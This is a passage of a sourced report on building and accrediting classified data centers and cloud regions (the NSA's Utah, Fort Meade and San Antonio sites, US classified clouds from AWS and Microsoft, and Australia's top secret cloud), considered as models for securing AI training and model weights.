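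KSL's *Electrical failures confirmed at NSA data center* quotes an October 2013 statement in which the NSA gave a third figure, 1.2 million square feet of enclosed space on about 247 acres. This is the best figure for the finished buildings, since the 500,000 square feet of support facilities included structures such as an electrical substation and fuel storage that may not have a roof. Contractors list 1.4 million and 1.45 million square feet on their own pages without explaining what they count. Earlier reports also give different acreages, 120 and 200, but the difference is unimportant.

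The computers occupy about a twelfth of the enclosed space, according to the NSA. Most of the rest is used to power and cool them. The engineering firm Jacobs, in *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah's growing digital economy*, lists a chiller plant, water treatment and storage, fuel storage, fire suppression, and enough generators and batteries to back up the entire electrical load. The center also has offices, a vehicle inspection building and a visitor control center.

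The official power figures come from the NSA's fiscal 2010 budget request. A forum post, Democratic Underground's *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates* (2009), preserves a copy. The NSA asked for a data center with 30 megawatts of "technical load", the budget's term for IT load, and for infrastructure that could support 65 megawatts later. Press reports presented the 65-megawatt figure as the site's total demand. McCombs and Foy describe the site as "constantly using 65 megawatts".

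These figures can't both be exact, because cooling and other building loads come on top of the IT load. KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection* gave an expected electricity cost of $40 million a year. A constant 65 megawatts would cost that much at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large customer, so 65 megawatts may have been close to the expected total. It is safest to treat 65 megawatts as the capacity the NSA planned for. The computers' actual power draw is not public.

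The data center's 65 megawatts, spread over 100,000 square feet, comes to 650 watts per square foot, nearly all of which turns into heat. The NSA planned to use 1.5 to 1.7 million gallons of water a day for cooling and to recycle about a third of it to irrigate Bluffdale's parks. It also asked for a design capable of Tier 3 reliability, a data center rating that means staff can take any one piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. That requires spare equipment throughout, which takes up space, needs switching gear and adds places where wiring can go wrong.

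### Ten failures in thirteen months

The NSA planned to open the center in stages. The first of four units was due in October 2012, according to project documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. In a notice that supports this, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2012) said it intended to pay the builders about $8 million to operate and maintain the first two parts of the project for a year, starting on 20 August 2012.

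The first electrical failure came on 9 August, eleven days before that date. Nine more followed, the last on 25 September 2013. All ten were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors. This can happen when insulation fails or the gap is too small for the voltage. The current heats the air until it conducts electricity well, and keeps flowing until a protective device cuts it off. By then the arc may have melted metal and blown the electrical cabinet apart. One project official described such a failure to the Journal as "a flash of lightning inside a two-foot box."

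Each failure did up to $100,000 of damage, a small sum for a project of this size. The larger expense came from not knowing why the failures kept happening. Investigators needed six months to explain the first two, and the causes of the other eight were still unknown when the Journal published its report in October 2013. The contractors brought in more than 30 independent experts, who ran 160 tests and spent 50,000 hours on them, about as much as 25 people working for a year. They still could not say for certain what was causing the failures or how to prevent them.

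The Corps then sent the Tiger Team, a group of investigators from its headquarters. According to The Register's account of the Journal's story, the team blamed the effort to "fast-track" the project, which had bypassed the usual quality controls in design and construction. The builders had no clear plans for the electrical system, so they could not tell how a change in one part would affect the others. The contractors proposed modifications to the equipment, including devices to isolate failed parts. The team called those devices a stopgap and found no sign that the modifications would prevent more failures.

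The joint venture, the Corps and the NSA were more confident in public. The joint venture acknowledged problems with a "unique and highly complex electrical system" but said it had determined the causes and was installing a permanent fix. Norbert Suter, the Corps' chief of construction operations, said the team had identified the cause and the contractor was correcting it. An NSA spokeswoman said the failures "have been mitigated." Harvey Davis, the NSA's director for installations and logistics, wrote to Congress that the problems were far less severe than the media had reported, according to Dice's *NSA Denies Datacenter Disaster; Facility Opening On Time* (2013).

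Suter's statement is hard to reconcile with a report that his own organization's investigators had written a week earlier. The investigators may have changed their minds, or Suter may have meant one cause among several. The report deserves more weight than the press statements, because the investigators were telling colleagues whether the repairs would work, while everyone who spoke publicly wanted the building accepted. But the Corps had supervised the construction, so a finding that the contractors cut corners also reflected on its supervision.

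Backup generators had also failed numerous tests, and officials disagreed about whether they understood why, according to *NSA Says It Has 'Mitigated' Meltdowns At Utah Data Farm*, an NPR report carried by Vermont Public. The Corps later said the generators had an airflow fault. The Journal reported disputes over whether the electrical controls were adequate. The Corps replied that it had found nothing wrong with the computers running them, though the many electrical components needed close adjustment to work together. An unnamed person familiar with the construction told Forbes that the builders had put equipment too close together and used inadequate wiring. Rocky Mountain Power, the local utility, checked its own records for the times of the failures and concluded that the fault was inside the NSA's system.

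The failures delayed the center's first unit by a year, and the NSA was preparing to start it in October 2013 instead of October 2012. Most reports describe this as a one-year delay to the center, but the whole project was not due until October 2013, according to ENR's *Construction of national cyber security center gets under way in Utah*, written around the groundbreaking. The usual date given for actual completion is May 2014, about seven months later and some 44 months after the contract award.

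The contract could originally have run until 15 January 2014, but a later amendment shortened it to 23 September 2013. The contract record includes no reason for the change, though the earlier end date is consistent with the Tiger Team's complaint about haste. The project finished only about four months after the original end date.

### Ordinary engineering, not security

The Tiger Team blamed the failures on rushed design and skipped checks, and the contractors blamed a complicated electrical system. No published account attributes the failures to security requirements. A commercial data center with the same load, schedule and degree of backup could have failed in the same way.

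Secrecy could have done harm indirectly, such as by limiting who could review the drawings. But no one involved is reported to have said so, and the contractors brought in more than 30 outside experts when they needed them. The NSA's urgency probably contributed to the fast schedule, but urgency is not a security requirement, and AI companies are in at least as much of a hurry. The Register briefly considered sabotage by malicious software but concluded that a more likely explanation was disagreement between officials and contractors over the controls, combined with too tight a schedule.

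Some disputes were still open after the tenth failure. In *Life Safety Inverter Fire Alarm System Connections* (2013), a letter dated 28 October that the Corps later released in redacted form, a Corps contracting officer told the joint venture that its installation of the life safety inverters did not comply with the contract. The builders had wired the fire alarm system to a smoke detector in each inverter's enclosure instead of having it monitor the inverter itself, and had connected temperature sensors to the wrong control system. Inspectors make similar complaints at hospitals and office towers.

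The main gap in the evidence is the Tiger Team's report, which reached the public through the Journal's reporting. The group Drone Watch requested the team's reports from the Corps under the Freedom of Information Act, in a request titled *Bluffdale data center meltdown reports/assessments and contracts* (2013). The full text could show that security rules contributed to the NSA building's failure, though the Journal was looking for causes and would have had little reason to omit that one.

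### Physical security spending and accreditation

Few public records show what the NSA spent to protect the Utah site. The congressional records that LaPlante consulted in 2009 included $9.3 million for a vehicle inspection facility and $6.8 million for perimeter fencing, together about 1.3 percent of the main construction contract. Both were first-phase items, so later budgets may have added more. For comparison, The Register puts electrical work at $52 million in the first phase and $340 million in later phases.

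The budget text for fiscal 2010 also required access controls and a visitor center for the data center's staff, separate from a temporary one for construction workers. The NSA promised to ensure the "physical and technical security" of the construction site. These arrangements are consistent with the construction security plan that ODNI's rules require, although the text mentions neither such a plan nor a SCIF.

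At least part of the Utah Data Center almost certainly had to become a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), because the center stores intelligence data for agencies that work with SCI. The NSA probably accredited its own building. How much of the 1.2 million square feet it accredited is unknown. An official could in principle have drawn the SCIF perimeter around the computer halls and left the chillers and generators outside it but within the fence.

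### A 60-megawatt SCIF at Fort Meade

The Defense Department's budget for fiscal 2013 describes the High Performance Computing Center that the NSA built at its headquarters, with about 60 megawatts of technical load and a total cost of $860.6 million. The budget states that construction includes building the center as a SCIF, which is official evidence that the government considered a computing facility with that much electrical capacity suitable for physical accreditation.

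The department asked for the money in yearly installments, including $300.5 million for fiscal 2013 and a planned $431 million for 2014. It estimated the construction cost at $748.4 million before contingencies, supervision and design.

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical systems and primary electrical service | $253.6 million | 34% |
| Mechanical systems, including cooling | $118.4 million | 16% |
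| Building enhancements, probably including SCIF construction | $65.2 million | 9% |
| Items labeled as security or access control | $53.2 million | 7% |
| Everything else | $258.0 million | 34% |

The security row combines $21.7 million for the site perimeter, $15.1 million for protecting the building, $9.2 million for security during construction, and $7.2 million for temporary visitor and vehicle checkpoints. Some of this money pays for protection against terrorism, which a SCIF does not necessarily need. The table does not list the extra cost of SCIF walls, doors and shielding separately. The department says that enhancements "for IT and security" include the SCIF construction, so this cost is probably part of the $65.2 million.

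Security would make up about 16 percent of construction costs if all of that row went to it, and 7 percent if none did. The department also expected to spend $40 million from other budgets on equipment, furniture, IT and security fittings. Counting all $40 million as security would raise the share to about a fifth. Even on this deliberately high estimate, security costs much less than power and cooling. These estimates predate construction, and the final accounts may differ.

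Several features of the design would suit a larger site. The NSA split the center into modules and planned to finish the first in June 2014, 18 months before the last. If it meant to use the first module while crews built the others, the stricter rules for work beside an operating SCIF would have applied. The budget also shows the air-handling units outside the computer floor, so technicians can service them without walking among the machines. The NSA may have chosen this layout to reduce noise and vibration, but it also helps security.

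Kiewit's *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, the builder's page for the project, gives the building's area as 570,000 square feet and lists protection against TEMPEST risks and high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. TEMPEST countermeasures are therefore feasible at a center that uses this much power, though it is not clear whether they cover every data hall or only some equipment. The equipment occupies about 70,000 square feet, roughly an eighth of the building, according to Timmons Group, the project's civil engineers.

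The schedule began with an environmental review covering a part of the base called Site M. The NSA published its *Draft Environmental Impact Statement Addressing Campus Development at Fort George G. Meade* in July 2010 and the final version in September, according to the Department of Defense's Federal Register notice, *Final Environmental Impact Statement (EIS) Addressing Campus Development at Fort Meade* (2010). Design of the computing center started in December 2010. The department planned to award the construction contract in October 2012, start building that December and finish in December 2015.

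Work on the NSA's Maryland data center started in May 2013, according to Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Building $860 Million Data Center in Maryland* (2013). By early 2014 the date for full operation had moved to 2016. ExecutiveGov's *New NSA data center to use wastewater based coolant* (2014) reports that the agency planned to spend $40 million on a pumping station and up to $2 million a year on treated county wastewater to cool the machines. The center was part of a building program on 240 acres, which DENIX's *East Campus Reclaimed Water Team Nomination* (2019) describes as a multibillion-dollar effort that also included offices for the NSA and the Marine Corps' cyber command.

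That program has since begun a much larger SCIF. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) describes an operations building of 760,000 square feet in which the "entire structure" will meet SCIF standards. The building is mostly offices, so it offers little evidence about power or cooling, but it shows that a SCIF can be that big. Construction began in July 2024, and the department expects it to end in November 2028. The budget sets aside $10 million, a little over 1 percent of the estimated contract cost, for special costs such as clearing personnel and the time workers lose waiting for escorts.

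Escorts become a bigger problem when builders work beside a facility already in use. In the 2013 budget, the department requested $30 million for a generator building at a satellite ground station on Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado. It warned that work there was more complex than at similar bases because crews had to schedule outages on nights and weekends, wait for escorts, and design without full access to the buildings. The Utah builders had mostly empty land, but an AI company that keeps expanding a campus after training begins would face conditions closer to Buckley's, at least near the accredited halls.

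### A former chip plant in San Antonio

The Utah and Fort Meade centers were new buildings, but in San Antonio, Texas, the NSA converted a former Sony chip factory. Baltimore Nonviolence Center's *Big Brother is coming* (2009), a repost of a magazine-style article and a weak source, dates the plan to 2005 and gives the plant's size as 470,000 square feet. The NSA announced the data center in April 2007. Data Center Knowledge reported around then that San Antonio had the cheapest electricity in Texas, and that the state's separate power grid was less exposed to outages spreading from elsewhere. The site opened in 2010, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *NSA Texas Cryptology Data Center, Texas*.

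The conversion therefore took at least three years from announcement to opening, which is not obviously faster than building from scratch. A former chip plant is also unusually well suited to conversion. Chip factories need strong floors and a great deal of power and cooling, so Sony's plant probably already had much of what a data center requires, whereas an ordinary warehouse would have little of it. The budget documents don't give the conversion's cost or the data center's power, so we can't tell how much of the old plant the NSA could reuse.

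The NSA has stayed at the old Sony site in San Antonio, apparently because it found the site satisfactory. Texas Standard reports that more than 3,000 people work for the agency in the city and that the site includes a cryptology center and three other buildings. In its 2026 budget request, the Defense Department describes a leased campus of about 100 acres with six facilities, including a data center, offices and a warehouse. The department rates all 952,713 square feet as adequate for the NSA's classified work.

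The NSA was a tenant there, and the department now wants to buy the campus for $500 million, partly because of a 2025 policy of cutting leases across the military. The department also argues that the NSA can stay only as long as the landlord is willing, and that owning the property would remove the risk of it coming under foreign ownership, control or influence. The NSA evidently accepted that risk for years. But many AI developers rent data centers from other companies, and an agency asked to sponsor a SCIF in one of them would have the same reason to ask who owns the building and who might buy it.

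## Secret and top secret cloud regions since 2017

Amazon opened its second classified region in 2017, three years after the CIA's. It held data classified up to secret, and AWS offered it to more customers. Intelligence agencies could order from it through their existing C2S contract, and other government customers could use it if they had their own contract and access to a secret-level network. An agency no longer had to run a special competition for a private copy of Amazon's cloud, as the CIA had done in 2012.

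Amazon has since opened two more classified regions. Microsoft has opened at least five, and Oracle has several.

### What opened, and when

Companies rarely publish the day on which an official signed an approval, so most entries in the "Approved" column are limits.

| Region | Level | Announced | Approved | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret, now Secret-East | Secret | 2017 | 2017, after the announcement | 2017 |
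| Azure Government Secret (three regions) | Secret | 17 April 2019 | 12 December 2019, for pilots | 6 July 2020, to the whole Defense Department |
| Azure Government Top Secret (two or more regions) | Top secret | 7 December 2020 | By 16 August 2021 | 16 August 2021 |
| AWS Top Secret-West | Top secret | Late 2021 | Before the announcement | Late 2021 |
| AWS Secret-West | Secret | 10 June 2025 | By 22 October 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
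| Oracle's government regions (ten) | Unclassified to top secret | Not given | By May 2026 | By May 2026 |

The dates for Amazon's regions come from the company, except for the day it announced Secret-West, which comes from Intelligence Community News' *AWS Secret-West Region to launch*. AWS (2025) announced the region's opening 134 days later. That interval is a poor measure of construction time, because Amazon promised in June to open the region within the year and must already have been well into construction.

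Oracle's entry has little detail. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle counts ten regions for the US government and its customers. They cover unclassified work, secret work at Impact Level 6, top secret work, and special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than its classification level alone would. The count does not separate the classified regions from the rest. Google's air-gapped product has no row because Google sells it as a self-contained system that can run at a site the customer chooses, not as a region.

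Amazon and Microsoft do not state in their announcements whether the buildings stand on government or company land. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* places Top Secret-East in northern Virginia, but Amazon disclosed only that Top Secret-West is more than 1,000 miles away. The indirect evidence favors company sites. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) describes Microsoft's government clouds as having their own data centers. An Amazon job advertisement on ClearanceJobs, *Physical Security Industry Specialist*, seeks someone to manage the security design of "our ICD 705 and NISPOM facility builds and expansions". NISPOM is the rulebook for private companies that hold classified information, and a company that only installed servers in government halls would have less need of such a person. Still, a company can build on a military base,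 so this inference could be wrong for any one region.

### Microsoft's eight months from construction to opening

Microsoft's top secret cloud is the only entry in the table with a public date for the end of construction. On 7 December 2020, Microsoft announced that it had "recently completed the buildout" of the regions and was working with the government on accreditation (*The broadest range of cloud innovation across US government data classifications*; date from Route Fifty's *Microsoft introduces Top Secret cloud*, 2020). It declared the regions open 252 days later, on 16 August 2021 (*Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*, 2021).

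The 252-day interval does not measure how long accreditation took, because neither end is an accreditation milestone. The buildings had "recently" been finished when the interval began, which could mean a week or three months earlier, so they stood finished for longer than 252 days before the regions opened. Officials may also have signed some approvals well before August. The interval combines two approvals, since Microsoft reported both an authority to operate under ICD 503 and facilities accredited to the ICD 705 standards. Microsoft opened the regions with more than 60 services.

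Under ICD 705 the Accrediting Official approves the design before building begins, so by December 2020 the remaining physical work should have been the final inspection, the paperwork and any repairs. My guess is that the software took longer, but Microsoft has not published a breakdown. The interval sets a loose upper limit of eight months, plus whatever time "recently" covered, on the last stage of physical accreditation for at least two top secret sites.

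Microsoft also faced contract deadlines. In October 2019 it won the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud deal. According to Nextgov's *Microsoft Upgrades Classified Cloud Offering* (2020), the winner had to be able to host secret work within 180 days of the award and top secret work within 270. The CIA had also given Amazon 270 days in 2013. Amazon sued over the JEDI award and work under the contract stopped, so it is unknown whether Microsoft could have met the deadlines. Its top secret regions opened some 22 months after the award, by which time the Pentagon had canceled JEDI.

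The approval of Microsoft's secret regions is better documented. In April 2019 the company opened two of them for a private preview, "pending accreditation", according to its post *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5*. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves cloud services for the Defense Department, then admitted customers in stages. Edwards (2019), in *Pentagon Issues 90-Day Impact Level 6 Accreditation to Microsoft Azure*, reports that the first authorization, on 12 December, lasted 90 days and covered pilot projects to test policies and procedures. The four pilot customers could not use real operational data, according to FedScoop's *All of the DOD can now use Microsoft’s secret cloud*. DISA renewed the authorization in March 2020 with the same limits, then lifted them for one year on 6 July.

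Microsoft's secret regions took 446 days, nearly fifteen months, to go from preview to unrestricted use. This can't be compared directly with the time top secret approval took, because the two periods are measured from different starting points and the lawsuit had removed any deadline. DISA (2020) dates the original authorization to February 2019, which is probably a mistake, since Microsoft was still describing the regions as unaccredited two months later and a Defense Department spokesman gave the December date.

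Microsoft reported in *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* that the facilities for its secret regions also met ICD 705, the SCIF standard, which collateral secret data alone would not require. It did not explain the choice. Intelligence agencies were among the intended customers, and meeting the standard would have let them bring in compartmented material.

### What a classified region copies

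A classified region uses the same design as the commercial cloud but runs on separate hardware. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that its secret regions used the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud, in dedicated data centers. According to Redmondmag, the government clouds have their own network fiber and their own staff, all US citizens. Staff in the secret regions also hold clearances.

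The control software has to be separate too. When a customer of a public cloud asks for a server, control software checks the request, finds a free machine and starts it. An air-gapped region cannot reach software running elsewhere, so it needs a complete copy inside, with its own user accounts.

Classified regions also keep the public cloud's layout. According to AWS, a top secret region's availability zones are close enough together that a customer can write data to two of them at once. The regions are far apart from each other, more than 500 miles in Microsoft's secret cloud, so that a disaster in one leaves the others running. This dispersal makes them an awkward model for an AI training campus, which concentrates its chips because they exchange data constantly. A region may have a lot of computing in total even if no single accredited building is especially large.

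Copying the design of an unclassified cloud in a classified region lets customers write and test software in the unclassified cloud and then move it to the classified one. Microsoft calls this "build low and deploy high". The provider also benefits because its engineers maintain one design.

Several parts resist copying:

- **Services.** Each one needs approval before customers can use it. Microsoft's secret regions offered about 35 services in March 2020 and 73 by August 2021. In December 2020 its unclassified government cloud already had 137 approved at the highest level of FedRAMP, the government's security program for unclassified cloud services.
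- **Staff.** Amazon's advertisement requires an active top secret/SCI clearance with a polygraph, plus five years of experience applying ICD 705 and related rules. Few people have both.
- **Spare capacity.** A public cloud can offer thousands of servers at short notice because its many customers are busy at different times. A classified region has fewer customers to share the cost of idle machines.
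- **The site.** Amazon's specialists take part in design reviews, inspect and catalog key stages of construction, check TEMPEST measures, and interpret the variances that Accrediting Officials allow. They have to do this again for every building.

Accreditation has become routine in the sense that Amazon has a standing group, Security Design and Accreditation, that takes buildings through the process. An AI company starting its first accredited site would have to hire such a team or pay to use a cloud provider's.

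### Five suppliers instead of one

In November 2020 the CIA awarded Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), the successor to its C2S contract, to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google. Only Amazon had a top secret cloud at the time, and about a year later Defense One reported that Microsoft was the only other contract holder with one. At least three companies therefore held places on the contract without a top secret cloud, which fits the 2020 draft's plan for providers to get their buildings accredited after the award. A place on such a contract helps a company without an accredited site find an agency with a reason to sponsor one, which is the hardest early step.

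Defense One does not give the CIA's reasons for choosing several suppliers, so they can only be inferred from the circumstances. An agency with one approved provider has little leverage over price and no alternative if the service fails. Microsoft marketed its top secret regions in 2021 as a way to carry out "a multi-cloud strategy". The Pentagon had also just dropped a single-winner contract that was tied up in litigation, and it invited four companies to bid on the replacement. In 2026 the department said its AI agreements were meant to avoid dependence on one vendor.

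Mike Waschull, then the intelligence community's acting chief information officer, said in October 2021 that the agencies were looking hard at their own data centers and closing some in favor of the commercial cloud. One reason he gave was the ability to combine open and classified data in one place.

Spreading the work did not end the lawsuits and protests. In August 2021, the NSA chose Amazon for a contract worth up to $10 billion to modernize its main data repository. Microsoft protested, and in October the GAO recommended that the NSA reevaluate the bids. Amazon has since listed the contract among its awards, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

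On 30 June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced a cloud environment built with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that the environment will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and production sites. Restricted Data has its own law and access rules, so the announcement extends the commercial cloud model to a separate system of secrecy.

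### Contractors as tenants

Until 2026, defense contractors generally had to build and maintain their own computers for the classified work they ran themselves. On the same day as the NNSA announcement, Amazon opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets them run that work in Amazon's secret region instead. The service is open to members of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government oversees private companies and research institutions that handle classified information.

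DISA has authorized the service at Impact Level 6, but each tenant also needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises most cleared contractors, under the same framework it applies to contractors' own classified systems. According to Amazon, the tenant then sets up a private network connection from its existing secure facility. Tenants therefore avoid building a classified data center, but they still need an approved room from which to use one. MeriTalk reports that each tenant gets its own tenancy within the region. Amazon describes this as a "physically and logically isolated environment" but does not specify whether that means separate servers, racks or halls.

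Dave Levy, Amazon's vice president for the public sector, said the service cuts the time to set up a classified environment from months to days. This compares buying and installing hardware with switching on existing capacity. It excludes the time a company needs to become eligible and the years Amazon spent working out the arrangement with DISA and DCSA. The first tenant, Northrop Grumman, had secure facilities and cleared staff long before it signed up.

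### Whether an AI company could be a tenant

An AI company could become a tenant if it had classified work to do. Under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR Part 117), it would need a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a contract that requires such access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also examines foreign ownership, control or influence, which could be slow for a developer with large foreign investors.

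The leading developers seem able to get sponsorship. OpenAI was among eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 to bring AI to the Defense Department's classified networks.

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced by or for the government. Model weights that a company trains with its own money for public sale ordinarily meet none of these conditions, however damaging their theft might be, so training them is not a classified workload. Secret Cloud for Industry does seem well suited to a model that a company adapts on secret data under a defense contract.

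Companies can still bring unclassified products into a classified region. AWS runs a program that helps technology firms get their software approved for its secret and top secret clouds. But hosting a commercial model in such a region would do little to prevent its theft. Even if the copy inside the region were safe, the copies on the training campus and on the servers used by public customers would be as exposed as before.

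The service also handles data only up to the secret level and operates only in Secret-East. AWS includes private industry among the users of its top secret cloud, but the Impact Level 6 authorization does not cover that cloud.

The government could get around the ownership rule by paying for a training run. The weights would then be produced for the government, and officials could classify them. The company would need the government's permission to offer the model to the public, and few developers would accept this condition for the model their revenue depends on.

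## Top secret clouds for Australia and the United Kingdom

American agencies that buy classified cloud services publish contract ceilings but little about the buildings. Australia has disclosed more. On 4 July 2024, its government announced that AWS would build a Top Secret Cloud for its intelligence agencies and armed forces, and gave a price and a starting date. News reports gave the number of sites. Britain's intelligence agencies signed a contract with AWS in 2021, but much less about it is public.

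### What Australia ordered

AWS's partner is the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which collects foreign signals intelligence and advises on cyber security, much like the NSA. The Office of National Intelligence, which sponsors the program, says in *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* that ten intelligence agencies will share the system.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence* commits "at least $2 billion" in Australian dollars over ten years, about US$1.35 billion according to TechRadar's *Australia is moving top secret intelligence data to the cloud*. The money comes from previously announced government spending on cyber capabilities and defense computing.

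Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defense minister, said the cloud would be in place "from 2027" (Australian Department of Defence, transcript of *Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra*, 2024). The news agency AAP gave the date as mid-2027 (Giannini, *Top secret 'cloud' service to bolster Australian spies*).

Neither the release nor the press conference gave the number of buildings. *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence* (Greene, 2024) reported three data centers in secret locations. The Canberra Times' *Government invests $2b in secret cloud for national security* gave the same number, so it probably came from officials.

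| Item | As announced or reported in July 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Price | At least A$2 billion over ten years | Official |
| Sites | Three data centers | Reported |
| Start of service | 2027 | Official; mid-2027 is reported |
| Operator | A local AWS subsidiary | Reported |
| Owner of the buildings | Not given | None |
| Floor area and power | Not given | None |

The purchase had taken years. Brookes, in *AWS to build govt’s $2bn Top Secret cloud*, describes a long period of design and market testing, during which Amazon's main rival withdrew in 2022. sen.news identifies the rival as Microsoft and says its negotiations were well advanced.

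AWS had run a top secret cloud region for American agencies for ten years, which helped it win the Australian contract. Andrew Shearer, who headed the Office of National Intelligence, said Australia's agencies needed to work easily with their most important intelligence partners, and Marles wanted a common computing environment with US forces.

### Making a foreign company acceptable

The Pentagon screens its contractors for foreign ownership, but Australia knew from the start that Amazon was foreign-owned, so it needed safeguards that would work despite that. The safeguards it has described cover where the data is stored, who handles it and which country's law applies.

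Marles said all the data would stay in Australia, in purpose-built facilities, and travel over dedicated links. Iain Rouse of AWS Australia said the company would design and build the infrastructure to the Australian government's standards. Rachel Noble, then ASD's director-general, added that the buildings and the people with access to them would meet the same requirements as the government's existing top secret data centers.

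Australia's clearance rule may be stricter than its American equivalent. According to Giannini, everyone who builds or operates the cloud must meet Australian clearance requirements, whereas ICD 705 generally lets uncleared crews build a new SCIF inside the United States. Noble mentioned only people who will "access and use" the data centers, so the rule for construction workers may be looser than Giannini's report suggests. If the rule does cover them, it could badly slow the project. Brookes reported in *Australia’s Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty* that some experts doubted in 2025 that Australia had enough cleared people to build and run the cloud.

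Staffing raises a similar problem. In the United States, cleared American citizens support AWS's top secret cloud around the clock. AWS can't assign them to Australia's cloud unless the Australian government accepts their American clearances, so it needs a second group of operators, recruited from a much smaller population.

The legal safeguard is harder to judge. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that an American company possesses or controls, even data stored abroad. When a journalist asked whether the Act would apply to the new data centers, Noble said that it would not and that they would run under Australian law. Shearer called the system "fully sovereign", but neither explained the legal reasoning.

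The arrangement probably depends on Amazon's American parent being unable to access the data. A local subsidiary, an air gap and Australian operators would all help with that, but Amazon would still be an American company. Information Age's *Govt's Amazon cloud deal sows frustration in local industry* describes confusion among Australian technology companies about what "sovereign" meant. The critics have a point, because officials addressed only keeping the data out of American hands, and not whether Australia could run the cloud if Amazon or the US government stopped supplying updates and parts.

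Australia also has to trust code and equipment that come through Amazon. Rouse said that thousands of Amazon's engineers write the software and that the government chooses which services to use. Security clearances for the local operators don't check that code, although an air gap makes it much harder for malicious code to send anything out. American agencies have the same problem, and in the 2020 draft for its second cloud contract, the CIA asked providers about their suppliers three levels down. The Australian announcements don't describe a comparable check.

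One safeguard is to keep some data out of the cloud. Noble said the government would decide which top secret data moves and which stays in its existing data centers, which "will remain exclusively the purview of the Commonwealth". Giannini applied this quotation to the new buildings, which would mean that the government alone controls them, but the transcript shows that Noble was talking about the existing data centers.

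### Who owns the buildings and who approves them

It is not publicly clear who will own the new data centers. When asked whether it would, AWS referred the question to the defense department, according to sen.news. Greene reports that a subsidiary will run the cloud, but it could do so in a government building, as Amazon did for the CIA. Ownership affects who could sell the site later and what the A$2 billion buys.

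The *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27* lists assessing and authorizing top secret networks among the duties of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), with a target of resolving every request within the time agreed with the requesting agency. American agencies do something similar under ICD 503. ASD closed its certification program for ordinary commercial clouds on 2 March 2020 and later voided the existing certificates, according to its *Cloud assessment and authorisation FAQ* (2020).

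Australia also approves buildings separately. The Department of Defence's *Interim Public Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) has a separate control for "Physical Security Certification and Accreditation". The government did not announce which official will accredit the three data centers.

ASD negotiated the deal, will use the cloud, and is responsible for authorizing top secret networks. As with the CIA in 2013, combining these roles probably speeds approval, but it makes the judgment less independent. At lower classification levels, allies can rely on one another's reviews. Spain's cryptographic center assessed AWS for all of NATO before the alliance approved it in 2026, though only for data marked NATO Restricted, according to ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*.

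### Progress to October 2026

AWS was still developing the cloud in mid-2025, when iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract* reported the same price as the announcement, at least A$2 billion. The A$70 million contract in the headline is a separate three-year purchase of public cloud services.

ASD's accounts contain little information about the cloud. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists the agency's buildings and infrastructure at A$1,313 million in June 2025, up from A$947 million a year earlier. The total includes leased property, and ASD was opening offices around the country, so the increase can't be attributed to the cloud.

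AWS was not among the ten suppliers that received the most from ASD's published contracts that year, and the tenth received only A$18.6 million. ASD also withheld details of about 65 contracts, but together they were worth A$90 million, far too little to include the whole cloud deal. ASD may have paid AWS little by then, which would fit an arrangement like the CIA's, in which the company pays up front. The payments may also go through another department.

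Parliament's records add almost nothing about the cloud. The Australian Senate's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025), a summary of a hearing on 3 December 2025, lists three topics for ASD: investigations by the intelligence watchdog into its procurements, declarations of conflicts of interest, and post-quantum cryptography. The summary does not identify the procurements, so they may not include the cloud. Parliament of Australia records show that at another hearing ASD gave an update on funding for REDSPICE, the expansion program that includes the cloud.

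The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026–27 plan says the government has given REDSPICE priority in its latest defense investment program and that recruiting technical specialists "remains challenging". It does not mention the cloud, so the published target is still 2027, and there is no public confirmation that construction is on schedule.

A separate project gives some reason for doubt. Australia's defense department planned to put secret data in a large commercial provider's cloud, but the plan fell through, the department had to set up its own environment, and the data program that depended on it missed its deadline, according to iTnews' *OneDefence Data program to miss June delivery*. That project involved a lower classification level and a different contract, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's chances, but it shows that an announced plan for a classified cloud can fail late.

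### The British contracts

In 2021 Britain's three main intelligence agencies signed a cloud contract with AWS worth up to £1 billion, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon to build $1.3bn Australian defence cloud*. They wanted to use more AI and share data more easily. The article groups the deal with Amazon's "top secret" contracts in other countries, which suggests its classification level but does not officially confirm it. The reported £1 billion is a maximum, like the CIA's $600 million.

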